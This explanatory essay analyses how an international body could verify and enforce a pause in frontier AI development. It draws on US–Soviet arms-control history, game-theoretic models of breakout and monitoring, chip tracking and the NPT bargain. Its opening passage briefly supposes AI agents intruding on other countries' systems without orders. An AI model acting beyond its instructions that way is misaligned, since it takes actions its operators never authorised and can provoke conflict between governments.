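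AI agents could make false alarms much more common. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that when trust is low, a government may mistake a malfunctioning system for a coordinated attack, and that the speed of AI leaves less time to find out. Xiao suggests that the two countries explore ways to communicate about AI incidents, especially when nobody is sure who caused them. Suppose one country's agents intrude on the other's systems five times per round without orders, and the victim has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking each intrusion for a deliberate attack. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent per round. As companies run more agents, governments will have to get better at judging each incident to keep the overall risk from rising.

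In the case of the Chinese university, Beijing can see that an intrusion came from an American company, but not what the company told the agent to do. The joint office could ask for the agent's instructions and logs. It could also ask when the company trained the model, because a model trained before the pause on training does not breach it. It also matters whether the company shut the agent down afterwards and whether Washington reported the intrusion before Beijing complained.

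None of this evidence is conclusive, because a government that wanted to spy could write innocent instructions and forge the logs. The office could therefore limit how many accidents it excuses. For example, after a third similar intrusion, it might treat the failure to prevent them as a violation, without having to prove intent.

### The US–Soviet commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about their first agreements on nuclear weapons. These were the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The commission had no judge or inspectors. Each government appointed a commissioner, and the two sides met privately in Geneva. They notified each other of the weapons they had dismantled, reviewed the ABM Treaty after five years and discussed each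 other's complaints.

A current and a former American commissioner described the commission's early record in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The United States had raised eight questions by then. In 1973, it noticed new silos at Soviet missile sites that would have violated the interim agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviet side said they were launch-control posts. By early 1977 the Americans had concluded that this was true, and the false alarm did not end the agreement.

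In 1976, the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers. It admitted this before the Americans could raise it and predicted it would finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. It finished on time and kept to the restriction. A shared body could handle a lapse in AI restraint in much the same way, with an admission, a deadline and a limited penalty in the meantime.

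The Soviet Union also complained that the large shelters the Americans put over missile silos during construction work hid the silos from satellites. The United States insisted that the shelters were legal but cut their size by almost half. The Soviet side was still not satisfied.

The two witnesses had reasons to present the commission favourably, because they had run it and the Senate was considering a new treaty that relied on it. Both thought privacy had helped. Sidney Graybeal, the former commissioner, said the two sides could clarify an ambiguous act without outsiders immediately concluding that one had broken the agreement. Secrecy is awkward for a body whose findings are supposed to become focal points, because a secret finding cannot reassure other countries or the public. An AI body could investigate in private and publish only the result. Graybeal thought governments should reconsider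 whether to keep results secret once discussions had ended.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983, the United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, well away from the border. The American commissioner asked for work to stop, but his Soviet counterpart called the charge "groundless", according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet Union maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

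Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain why the dispute became so political. President Reagan had just announced a missile defence programme that was incompatible with the treaty, and a Soviet violation helped him answer the programme's critics. His administration also had little faith in the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, complained that the commission dealt with ambiguities when "the problem is violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

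In 1987, the Soviet Union let three members of Congress visit the site. They doubted that the radar was much use for tracking objects in space, but largely agreed that it was unsuitable for missile defence. In the commission, Soviet officials conceded that it was not much use for space tracking. The negotiator Viktor Karpov also admitted privately that the radar was in the wrong place. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, he suggested that Moscow might destroy it, and would expect a joint statement of satisfaction with the treaty in return. But the 1988 treaty review ended without a settlement, and the Americans said that new nuclear agreements were impossible while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it in September 1989, six years after the first complaint.

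Podvig and Woolf conclude that the commission gave the two sides a place to pursue their dispute and helped them reach a common understanding of the facts, but did not resolve the dispute. The incentive to settle came from outside the commission, because Soviet leaders wanted a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons and American officials had warned that the Senate might not approve one while the dispute continued.

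A later dispute went worse. In 2013, the United States told Russia that it suspected a breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned certain land-based missiles. The treaty's commission did not formally meet about this until late 2016. The United States never gave Russia its main evidence, the two governments never agreed on the facts, and the treaty ended in 2019. But neither government was as committed to arms control as Gorbachev had been, so an earlier meeting might not have saved the treaty.

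The United States could wait six years over the Krasnoyarsk radar because it was slow to build and had doubtful military value. A body overseeing a 90-day pause in AI training would have to issue a provisional finding within days.

### How much power to give it

In a 2018 research agenda on AI governance, the political scientist Allan Dafoe set out four models for an international body, each with more power than the one before:

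- **A safety agency** sets and administers standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance.
- **An agency that verifies and rules** also checks whether states comply, and authorises other states to impose sanctions if they do not. Dafoe compared it to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- **An enforcement body** has enough power of its own to make states cooperate.
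- **A development authority** controls the dangerous technology itself, as the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War would have done. For AI, it would need a monopoly on developing the systems that matter strategically.

Dafoe thought a safety agency was almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. For the stronger bodies, it was unclear whether great powers would ever give up so much control, or how to prevent a slide into totalitarianism. The US–Soviet commission had less independence than any of the four, because it could settle only what both sides agreed on. The joint office in the 90-day example would need to verify and issue rulings, but it could start without the authority to approve sanctions.

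### Whether states would have complied anyway

States usually keep their treaties, even treaties that nobody enforces. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) attribute this to states choosing which treaties to sign. They compare it to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. The orchestra's steady performance doesn't show that rehearsals are unnecessary.

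They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and argue that deeper treaties need more enforcement. In their example, two states would set tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent reduction. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent.

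The agreements that the US–Soviet commission oversaw were mostly shallow by this standard. The interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, and the next treaty would have let total nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Podvig and Woolf add that both countries already doubted the value of missile defences when they agreed to limit them. The commission's record may therefore be good because neither government much wanted to do what the agreements banned.

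The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whose work Downs and colleagues criticise, think most breaches come from unclear terms, limited capacity or changed circumstances. They argue that states need help and consultation more than punishment, and that a high chance of discovery can deter cheating by reducing the expected gain. Downs and colleagues accept that transparency matters but give examples of deliberate cheating, especially on trade, where governments broke the rules to please domestic industries. Members later gave the WTO faster and more automatic procedures for punishing violations as trade commitments deepened.

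The INF Treaty is a harder case for Downs and colleagues, because it eliminated a whole class of missiles without formal enforcement. They concede that it looks like deep cooperation, as does the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. But they doubt that the cuts should be measured against what the old Soviet Union would have done, since Gorbachev's government might have made many of them anyway. Podvig and Woolf likewise report that most experts think the political change came before the treaties.

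A further reply depends on which game the states are playing. In an assurance game, what a state would have done without a treaty depends on what it expected its rival to do. A treaty without sanctions might have perfect compliance because it required nothing, or because it removed the fear that made each side race, and compliance rates cannot distinguish these cases. Downs and colleagues agree that coordination problems need little enforcement, so their objection is strongest if a state gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. In that case, a body that only publishes findings could sustain small steps but probably not a long pause.

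One of their examples suggests how to get deeper cooperation without a world police force. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success. Governments then agreed to require tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check the tanks easily, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied. The ports played the same role as the merchants who refused to trade with a known cheat. An AI body might similarly certify data centres and ask chip suppliers to check the certificates.

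### When a clean report misleads

A body that misses a violation can do more harm than no body if its members stop looking for themselves. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, and that the body detects 60 per cent of cheats and never accuses the innocent. If it finds nothing, the chance that the rival is cheating falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.80), or about 9 per cent. The finding is useful, but a government that treats the 9 per cent as zero may cut its own intelligence work or let its companies fall further behind than is safe.

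The naval treaty the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War shows the danger. Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that Japan broke it systematically and often secretly, and that the United States missed most of the violations. American officials also knew of or suspected some violations, but domestic politics discouraged a response, so better detection would not have helped much in those cases.

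Even an honest government can make a false declaration. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, implied that civilian leaders had rejected American complaints about the Krasnoyarsk radar because the military had misled them about it. A government that relies on companies for information about AI could make the same mistake. The joint office would need to question developers directly instead of relying only on what their governments pass on.

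Members may also prefer a convenient finding to an accurate one. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007, Russia tested an existing missile with several warheads and declared it a new type. The treaty's commission agreed that inspectors would recognise the "new" missile by a red-painted box on its container. Podvig and Woolf use the episode to show how flexible such a body can be when both sides want to avoid a dispute. But the decision also let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have.

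The joint office could reduce these dangers by publishing what it had and had not checked. "We found no breach at the 12 data centres we visited" gives a government much less reason to relax than "there has been no breach", and it shows where national intelligence agencies still need to look.

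## Detection and the time left to respond

Discovering a breakout helps only if there is still time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's disclosure lag measures how long a competitor can hide its progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long a rival that breaks out would take to overtake the other country. He finds that this response window shrinks during a pause even if both sides keep to the agreement.

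### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In Gan's model, a laggard advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which he calls diffusion. In the simplest version, own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G₀ when the leader pauses, the laggard catches up after this many months:

ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

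Suppose the gap is 10 units, diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of it each month, and the laggard's own research closes another 0.34 units a month. The laggard starts out moving at about 1.7 units a month. If the leader moved at that speed before the pause, the laggard was six months behind. But the laggard slows to 1.0 unit a month when half the gap is left, and to less than 0.5 when one unit is left, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, twice the six-month lead.

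Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own plan for a pause. The six-month lead has some support. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The catch-up time has no comparable evidence, because no leading country has ever paused.

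### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop trying to make AI more capable but keep building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that this doubles a country's research capacity only every 12 months because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A laggard that breaks out in the second year of a pause has the same gap to close as at the start, but far more chips. Its catch-up time is 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.74 months after two years. A monitoring system that takes ten months to notice a breakout would be barely fast enough at first and too slow a year later.

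Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a breakout. He values a country's survival at 1 and control over the world's strategic future at 4, and assumes that each country expects half of that control unless one advances unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The four payoffs are therefore:

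- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose now that monitoring uncovers a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month. Over a response window of *w* months, the chance that it finds nothing is e^(−mw). A cheater who escapes detection gets 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it resumes development and the cheater gets 1.0. Restraint is at least as good as this gamble when

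2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Gan calls this number the temptation to break out. It corresponds to a 32 per cent chance of detection, which is (T − C)/(T − R), the same ratio that gave the lowest weight on the future in a repeated game. The necessary chance of detection stays the same throughout the pause, but a shorter window leaves less time to achieve it, so the monitoring has to become more intensive.

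Monitoring also reduces what each country gains from the agreement. In the example, a rate of *m* findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than mutual racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of about 6.9 months. If the window is shorter than that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

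| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so both countries would still accept the arrangement at month 18 but not at month 24. The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9.

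Even before then, racing remains an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to advance secretly, both will do so, even though they have paid for monitoring that would deter either from cheating alone. Monitoring can make mutual restraint possible, but each government still needs a reason to expect the other to hold back.

### What would lengthen the pause

The last month in which Gan's pause is supportable depends heavily on its terms.

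| Change to the main example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never supportable |
| The laggard has as much computing power as the leader | never supportable |

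Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable. In Gan's simulations, a three-year pause is about a third less likely to end in catastrophe if the laggard does as much safety research as the leader. Applying this reduction to the 10 per cent risk in the example raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.4 months.

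A laggard six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in only 4.4 months, because it would not depend on diffusion. Halving the cost of monitoring would bring the critical window below 4.4 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a pause that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep it from shrinking, although Gan does not work through this option. The chip industry would resist such a pause much more than a limit on training alone, but stopping chip growth could make a long pause easier to sustain.

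These months are not forecasts, since Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides his values for survival and control. He also assumes that a country has lost something decisive once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In his main calibration, a laggard that cheats from the first day passes it, but the leader resumes after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The laggard's breakout is therefore not decisive if only finishing first matters.

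The deterrence standard is also low. A 32 per cent chance of detection leaves a 68 per cent chance that a breakout succeeds. Even if both countries spent their whole monitoring budget from the first day, the chance of success would still be about 51 per cent. A government that wanted to keep that chance below 10 per cent would need 0.19 findings a month at the start, more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

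### When openness is dangerous

The monitoring cost in Gan's example covers money and staff, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think that states worry more about what inspectors learn. Their paper *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) examines why rivals keep buying weapons although an agreed limit would leave both better off. A state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go anywhere, so fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain the puzzle. States often refuse such access because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it.

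In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement must meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that the inspected state would not try it. It must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state would not do better by using the information to attack or outarm the other. Suppose deterring cheating takes a 60 per cent chance of detection in each period. If spies and satellites already provide that much, the two states can agree without inspections. If they provide only 40 per cent, inspectors have to supply the rest. But if inspections that raise the chance above 50 per cent would reveal enough to make an attack attractive, no level of openness satisfies both states. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring did not create this risk to the inspected state, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

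Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence could not establish on its own whether the programmes had stopped. It had missed most of Iraq's biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The inspections never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war.

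Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed the weaknesses of its forces, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers agreed to limit their largest warships, which Coe and Vaynman say spies could monitor reliably. Their claim seems too strong, since historians have found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

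The trade-off is worst for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian products, or close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which takes place in a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a state could do at many military bases. A limit on the number of chips in large data centres resembles the ban on production, while a ban on one kind of training resembles the ban on making weapons, because developers could do that training at many sites and it looks much like their ordinary work.

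The trade-off also depends on the country. Inspections reveal less about a state with a free press and privately owned facilities than about one that hides its economy and politics. By this reasoning, AI inspections would probably reveal more about China than about the United States, so China might see identical inspections as unequal. Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example during a change of leadership, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

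### What inspectors could check in 2026

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and divided enforcement into three tasks: monitoring the chips in declared data centres, making sure new chips go to such data centres, and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two technically feasible. If inspectors cannot tell what a declared facility is doing, they can have it switched off. The supply of new chips depends on very few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors.

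Inspectors have several ways to confirm where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies visits as established but invasive. A newer, less intrusive method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast enough answer proves the chip is near the server. Countries could test these methods on export controls before relying on them in a treaty.

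Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. A developer can keep records of a training run, and inspectors can rerun parts of it to see whether they get the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world to catch runs that the developer leaves out. Inspectors would still have to interpret this raw evidence of how the developer used the chips.

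Small data centres are harder to detect. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million and locate the data centres that hold about 15 per cent. Its search for data centres used public sources and covered only large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Analysts can recognise a data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment, but this may fail below about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

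A breakout may be small enough to hide. In Gan's main example, the laggard's own research goes only as fast as it would with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. If the leader had a million H100 chips, that share would be 17,000 chips, which a cheater could split between two sites that satellites might miss. The calculation is rough, and a real laggard might need many more chips, but it suggests that counting large data centres would not be enough to detect a breakout.

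Algorithmic research is even harder to detect, because developers can improve algorithms with few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A country could therefore keep improving its algorithms during a pause and begin a breakout with better methods, leaving its rival even less time to respond. Better algorithms would also let it train a dangerous model on fewer chips, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

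However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips. It would also need people, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. He lists 28 possible methods, including rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and permanent inspectors inside AI companies, like those the United States has kept at its nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent, because no member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory.

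This advantage may not last. If AI systems take over most research, a secret programme will need fewer people who might talk. Inspectors could monitor these systems more closely than human researchers without raising the same legal objections, but only if they knew where the systems were running.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Security built into AI chips could reduce the need for inspectors. *Part III* of a series of reports (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which is a secure processor attached to an AI chip. It can prove what the chip has computed or stop the chip from doing certain things. In a verification-based agreement, the devices only report on the chips' activity, and governments decide how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, they block forbidden computations under rules that governments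 can change only jointly.

Aarne and Petrie think the first design would probably be more stable, although the second looks safer. If one side abandons a verification-based agreement, the other can do the same at once, whereas rules built into chips still restrict the honest side after the other has found a way around them. In Gan's terms, the honest side takes longer to resume development, and a delay of only two months made his pause end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

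Aarne and Petrie also estimate when an agreement would hold. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Cheating does not pay if

(value of winning) × (chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (cheater's chance of winning) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater is more than 74 per cent likely to win. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, and even a small head start could make cheating too tempting.

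The result assumes that losing to a rival is no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.5, the first limit would fall from 74 to 61 per cent. An agreement could still hold if detection were quick, but it could withstand only a smaller head start.

Rules built into chips have an advantage if a breakout could succeed within hours, before anyone could respond to a report. They also make an agreement less likely to collapse suddenly. Under an agreement based on verification, both sides keep many unrestricted chips, which they could use for dangerous training as soon as the agreement failed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could add licences that a chip must renew to keep working. If a country claimed to have lost some chips, other countries could ask for proof that it had refused to renew those chips' licences.

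Both designs require each side to trust the hardware. One solution is to give every device two security processors, one made by each side, and lock the device if the processors disagree. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices, which would give them a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

### How to answer a breakout

The simplest response to a breakout is to resume racing. This requires no new powers, and in Gan's main example the threat is credible because resuming gives a country a payoff of 1.0 and continuing to wait gives it 0.6. The main objection is that resuming brings back the danger the agreement was meant to avoid, and if that danger is great enough, nobody will believe the threat. In Gan's simulations, an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep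 waiting than resume racing after a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters one. Safety research during the pause lowers the risk of a later race, which makes the threat credible after about six months. With these risks, the pause is supportable only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

Sanctions avoid restarting the race. The countries that supply chips, memory and chipmaking machines could stop selling to the cheater. But this takes effect slowly, because the cheater keeps the chips it already has. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the laggard's research capacity, as a chip embargo might, raises its catch-up time only from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion, which the leader might achieve by keeping its research secret, raises it to 14.9 months. Iraq was under sanctions for more than a decade, and the United States was still not convinced that it had given up its weapons programmes. Sanctions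 seem better suited to punishing small violations than to stopping a breakout that could succeed within a year.

Sabotage could work much faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that each could stop the other's project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Knowing this, neither side would start a project that the other could not tolerate.

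Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium without verification because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They favour inspections, and expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspectors, who could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence by threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it.

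The main objection is that sabotage could lead to war between nuclear powers. A government might misread an ordinary training run as a bid for superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the threat deters only leaders who already believe in it, and that it may not last, because better hardware and algorithms will change what each side can do. A project small enough to hide is also hard to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites easily find undeclared data centres, but this is doubtful for centres that draw less than about 10 megawatts.

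Threatening sabotage also makes inspections harder to accept. A list of data centres, with details of their power and cooling, is equally useful for verifying a pause and planning an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it complied, an idea they describe as speculative. This could protect the code, but a rival would still know where the data centre was.

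## The leader's gap and the exchange that can keep a laggard out of the race

A leader can keep a laggard from racing with offers as well as threats. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, study an exchange in which the leader shares part of its technology and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of work. Their precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which promises civilian nuclear technology to states that renounce nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps pass on this knowledge and checks that the recipients are not building bombs.

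### How the exchange works

In the model, two states each hold a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units. Neither knows how many units it will take to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Each round has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may discover one new unit. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states.
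3. If a discovery turns out to be the breakthrough, the discoverer gets a prize in every later round and the other state bears a cost.
4. If not, the leader decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

The two states also benefit from knowledge as they acquire it. They split the benefit of every unit they both hold, while the leader keeps all the benefit of the units only it holds. Shared knowledge causes no accidents, because the leader has already tested it.

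Under the exchange, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older unit, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps only the breakthrough itself. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard starts doing research, the exchange ends for good.

The leader never slows down under this exchange, so it is not pacing. Fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting, and Stafford and Trager expect the leader to feel less pressure to cut corners. But they do not model spending on safety, and a laggard that wanted the leader to slow down would need a separate promise. The laggard also has to accept that its rival will reach the breakthrough first, which is hard if it expects the winner to dominate it.

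### Neither too close nor too far behind

In one of the paper's examples, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery each round, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per round. Accidents from one state's research lower each state's payoff by 0.25 per round on average. The breakthrough adds 1 per round to the winner's payoff and subtracts 4 from the loser's. Both states give the future a weight of 0.95.

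| Gap between the states | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | would share | would rather race | Race |
| 2 units | would share | would stay out | Exchange |
| 3 units or more | would rather withhold | would stay out | Race |

A laggard one unit behind has too good a chance of winning to accept the exchange. A laggard three units behind would accept it, but the leader is not worried enough to offer it. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

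A leader that is very far ahead stops sharing because it gains more by withholding than it loses in the race that follows. Withholding one unit lets it keep an extra 0.45 in every later round, which has a present value of 8.55. The race lowers its payoff by only about 6.4, because the laggard has almost no chance of winning. The leader's only losses come from the laggard's accidents and from losing its exclusive knowledge slightly faster.

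The laggard in this example keeps racing however far behind it is, because ordinary discoveries are valuable in themselves. A round of research costs it 1.25, including its own accidents, and brings an expected benefit of 3.42. If a unit were worth 0.3 per round instead of 0.9, the expected benefit would be 1.14, and a distant laggard would drop out without being offered anything. A large gap can also lead to an exchange if accidents are costly enough, since even a safe leader will then share to stop the laggard from experimenting. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap is large enough to prevent a race.

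The exchange can depend on high stakes. If the harm from losing the race is 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard will stay out at any distance, but the leader will not share at any distance because it has too little to fear.

Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, but nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units, so it is hard to say where the two countries would fall in such a table. The direction of the effects is more useful than the numbers. If a leader waits until its lead is comfortable, it may no longer want the exchange, and a laggard that is catching up may no longer accept it.

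Even the direction of the effect depends on what would happen without a deal. *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), a theory of deals to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Stafford and Trager's. It finds that such deals are most likely when a weapons programme is rudimentary or close to success, and least likely in between. In that theory, a deal is possible only if costly conflict would otherwise follow, whereas nobody in their model can attack.

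### Why payments can fail where sharing works

The leader could instead keep its technology to itself and pay the laggard to stay out. The gap would then grow with every discovery. Suppose that at a gap of five units the laggard would give up racing even without payment. The laggard knows the leader will stop paying at that point, so at a gap of four it does better to race while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and has no reason to pay at four, so the laggard has a reason to race at three, and so on back to the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

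Sharing avoids this problem because it keeps the gap constant. The laggard's threat to resume racing is as effective in the tenth round as in the first, so the leader has the same reason each time to hand over the next unit.

Payments sometimes work where sharing does not. Sharing has the clearest advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. Governments that expect the breakthrough within a few years would therefore find the exchange harder to sustain, because the laggard would have little time to benefit from what it received.

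### When one side can hide its work

The basic model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager also consider two cases in which one state cannot.

In one scenario, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It cannot make much use of its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose it. Under some conditions the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader refuses to share in the first place. But if the breakthrough is far off, or accidents are likely or very harmful, the laggard does better to save the cost of research and accept the leader's technology.

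When the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard cannot demand a unit for each one, so the leader hands over units on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but if the leader makes no discoveries for long enough, the gap closes and it has nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader has been unlucky or is cheating.

These results suggest that the exchange is less fragile than it might seem, although in neither case can both states hide their work at once, as the United States and China could. The risk of an accident may also be a poor deterrent in AI. A secret training run could finish without an accident, and an accident serious enough to expose it might be the disaster that the exchange was meant to prevent.

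### The nuclear bargain

The NPT began as an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep other states from getting the bomb. By the end of 1966, the two had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. States without nuclear weapons objected that this would divide the world permanently into haves and have-nots. Several were close to being able to build a bomb, so the superpowers needed their signatures.

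Washington and Moscow revised the draft from the second half of 1967. The final treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in June 1968, commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. It also commits the nuclear powers to eventual disarmament, without setting a date. Many non-nuclear states also relied on an ally's nuclear protection, and *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) treats such guarantees as an important part of the regime.

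The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not subject nuclear and non-nuclear states to equal checks. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Iranian Nuclear Safeguards Concerns and the Integrity of the IAEA Safeguards System*, IAEA inspections began as reassurance for countries that exported nuclear technology. Since the treaty took effect in 1970, non-nuclear members have had to accept inspections of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty did not require the nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes, but the other states could at least see whether the promised reactors and training arrived.

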